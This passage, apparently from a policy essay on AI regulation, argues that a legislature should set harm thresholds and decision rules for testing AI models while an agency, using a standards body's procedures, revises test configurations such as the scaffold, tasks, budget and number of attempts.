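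A standards body can bring together more technical experts than most agencies can hire. But companies with models to test can afford to send the most people to its meetings, and voters can't remove its members. A standards body is therefore better suited to writing procedures, such as how to record interventions or estimate pass^k, than to choosing how much risk the public should accept.

The best arrangement divides the work between the legislature and an agency. The statute would state the harm, choose between the obtainable and dependable readings, and set the line, the decision rule and the limits on human help. It would also include a first test configuration in a schedule, so that the law works from its first day. The agency would revise the scaffold, tools, tasks, budget and number of attempts within the limits of the purpose clause, using the standards body's procedures. If the agency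 missed a review, the previous version would remain in force. If a revision would reclassify more than, say, a fifth of the tested models, the legislature would have to approve it, because a change of that size amounts to moving the line.
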